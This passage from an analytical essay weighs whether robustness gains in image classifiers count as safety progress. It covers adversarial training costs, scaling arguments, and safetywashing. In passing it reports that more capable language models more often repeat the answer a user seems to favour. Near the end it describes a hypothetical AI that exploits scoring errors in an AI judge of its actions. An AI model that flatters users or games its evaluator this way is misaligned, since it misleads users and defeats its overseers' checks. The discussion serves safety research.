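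The more cautious standard can count a loss of accuracy in a method's favour, which is strange for image classifiers. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply their own questionnaire to a well-known paper on training against attacks. They point out that the method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and requires considerably more computation for training, and conclude that it directly improves the balance between safety and capability. But a classifier's job is to recognise things, and each extra mistake on an ordinary image could also cause an accident. In the table above, training against attacks more than triples the error on ordinary images.

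Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that most image classifiers in use are not trained against attacks because of the drawbacks of doing so, which they hope research will reduce. Until then, the method can make differential progress in research while preventing very few failures in deployed classifiers.

Their rule makes more sense for general-purpose systems, where additional capability can be dangerous in ways that have little to do with the safety score. A classifier that can only sort photos into 1,000 categories poses few such dangers. CLIP is in between, because its robustness comes with broader abilities that people can use for many purposes.

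### Problems that larger models may solve

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually overtake more carefully designed ones. Ren and colleagues conclude from this that if a safety property improves as models grow, companies will improve it without help from safety researchers. They argue that safety researchers should therefore work on problems that will remain in larger models.

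This argument is about priority, not importance, since seeing in fog matters just as much even if larger networks will do it better. It also depends on the improvement continuing and on any remaining gap being small enough to tolerate.

For ImageNet-V2, the formula of Andreassen and colleagues shows what would happen if the trend continued:

| Ordinary accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Mistakes on shifted photos for each mistake on ordinary ones |
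|---|---|---|
| 76.2% | 64.2% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| 95% | 90.3% | 1.9 |
| 99% | 97.7% | 2.3 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 2.8 |

The gap in percentage points almost disappears, which fits Ren and colleagues' argument. But the ratio in the last column grows, so someone who relies on the ordinary error rate will underestimate the number of mistakes by a larger factor. Three mistakes in 1,000 instead of one won't matter much for sorting holiday photos, but they could matter for a system that guides a vehicle. The last rows extrapolate well beyond the models the formula is based on, and mislabeled test images would make those rows hard to check.

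ImageNet-V2 is also a favourable case for the argument, because the shift is mild and the trend very regular. On the tissue slides in Camelyon17, models with better ordinary accuracy were not reliably more accurate at a new hospital, so the argument does not justify leaving that problem to larger models.

Rare events may be another exception. In the 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues noted that models trained on internet data and on petabytes of driving data were still not robust to unusual situations on the road. They also argued that companies have reason to make their systems partly robust, but much less reason to prepare for events that nobody has experienced yet. Scale might therefore make models robust to fog but not to an upside-down stop sign. The observation about driving is from 2021 and doesn't cover later systems, but the point about incentives doesn't depend on model size.

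A technique that makes small networks more robust now can prevent failures in deployed systems, even if the largest models no longer need it. Many cameras and vehicles run small networks because of limits on cost and power, and hospitals may keep software for years.

Even so, a safety researcher may have better things to do. Hendrycks and Mazeika rated twelve research problems from one to three for importance, for neglect by other researchers and for how much progress seems possible:

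| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attacks | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Detecting unusual inputs or behaviour | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Honesty | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Making models averse to gaining power | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Corruption robustness is not on their list. They describe their ratings, now four years old, as rough and likely to change. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review gives some independent support for the low neglectedness score, at least in peer-reviewed research, since "noise and outliers" was its largest group. Neglectedness matters because one more researcher usually adds less to a crowded field than to an almost empty one.

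On balance, Ren and colleagues' argument is persuasive for researchers who care most about catastrophes and could work on almost any safety problem. It is much less persuasive for a specialist in medical imaging, who can do a lot to make models work reliably with scanners in new hospitals but perhaps very little to make language models honest.

### Capability and misuse

Ren and colleagues also object to counting every gain from capability as safety progress. More capable models may have fewer random accidents, but they can also do more harm when misused. The researchers found that more capable language models contained more knowledge that could help someone build weapons. A company that reports only the accidents it has prevented therefore leaves out part of the effect on total risk.

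The objection is correct about total risk but weaker for image classifiers. The evidence about weapons comes from language models, and a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object can't provide instructions for making a pathogen. Someone could still use a better classifier to identify targets or follow people.

It also does not separate default progress from differential progress. AugMix would help a weapon recognise its target through motion blur just as it would help a car recognise a cyclist. Hendrycks and Mazeika raise a similar concern about tools that find hidden malicious behaviour in a model, because such tools might lead armed forces to trust AI more. They judge that the benefits outweigh this risk. The possibility of misuse is a good reason to report accident risk and misuse risk separately, but it does not change the fact that a more robust network makes fewer accidental errors.

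More capable models can also do worse on safety tests that don't involve misuse. In the 2024 study, among both chat models and base models, the more capable ones were more likely to repeat the answer a user seemed to favour.

This result supports Ren and colleagues' view about where safety researchers should focus, because a developer who waited for larger models to solve the problem might have seen it get worse. New training methods could change the pattern, though, and the result doesn't apply to fog or blur, where larger networks usually perform better.

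### Four results judged in three ways

The table applies the three meanings to four kinds of result. A "larger model" here is one built for general performance, without a robustness technique.

| Result | Fewer failures in use? | Beyond the default course? | Good use of safety effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ImageNet-A score from a larger model | Probably. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but these photos are too unusual to show how many fewer. | No. The score rises steeply with ordinary accuracy. | No. Companies will build the larger model anyway. |
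| Lower mCE from a larger model | Yes, if the damage in use resembles the test's corruptions. | Mostly no. Only a gain beyond what accuracy predicts would count. | No, although checking the error rate before use is worthwhile. |
| Better corruption score at the same clean accuracy | Yes, under the same condition, and with no extra mistakes on clean photos. | Yes. General accuracy can't explain the gain. | Sometimes. It can help small or specialised systems, but many researchers already work on it. |
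| Resistance to gradient-based attacks | Only where attacks are common or costly enough to outweigh the lost accuracy. | Yes. Accurate ordinary networks still fail under attack. | Plausibly. The problem is important and scale has not solved it, but the field is crowded. |

The first two rows explain much of the disagreement about image robustness. Larger models can prevent real failures without any contribution from safety research. A company may truthfully say that its new classifier is safer in fog, but it is safetywashing if it presents the improvement as its safety team's achievement.

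A gain in corruption robustness at the same clean accuracy has the best claim to be safety progress. The claim becomes less certain when a method costs some accuracy. Suppose the method loses $c$ points of accuracy on ordinary photos and gains $g$ points on damaged ones. It reduces the total number of mistakes only if the share of damaged photos is greater than

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, adding pictures repainted in artistic styles to AugMix lowered the mCE from 68.4 to 64.9, but raised the error on undamaged photos from 22.4% to 25.2%. Since AlexNet's average error on damaged photos is 78.9%, the 3.5-point drop in mCE is equivalent to about 2.8 points of accuracy. Both $c$ and $g$ are therefore about 2.8, and the combination makes fewer mistakes than AugMix alone only if more than half of the photos are damaged as badly as those in ImageNet-C. Reporting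 only the mCE would make the combination look like the safer choice for everyone.

Among Taori and colleagues' ResNet-50s, training against attacks lowered accuracy by 13.7 points on ordinary photos and raised it by 39 points on attacked ones. At those rates, the training reduces total mistakes only if attackers have altered more than 26% of the photos, and few systems face that many attacks. But an attacker chooses the mistake, so it may do far more harm than an ordinary one. If it does 100 times as much harm, the training is worth using once attackers alter about 0.35% of the photos.

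Even a system under constant attack may gain less than this suggests. The usual test allows only changes too small for a person to notice, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that real attackers have no such limit. Someone trying to get past a copyright filter can rotate the picture or distort it visibly, as long as the filter fails to recognise it.

The case for putting scarce effort into attacks rests more on future systems than on photo classifiers. Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine an AI that seeks the highest score from a second AI that judges how well its actions fit human values. The first AI would in effect be attacking the second, because it could exploit any scoring error to get a high score without acting in line with those values. They concede that limits on small pixel changes may be irrelevant here, but expect that the general method of training against an attacker could still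 carry over.
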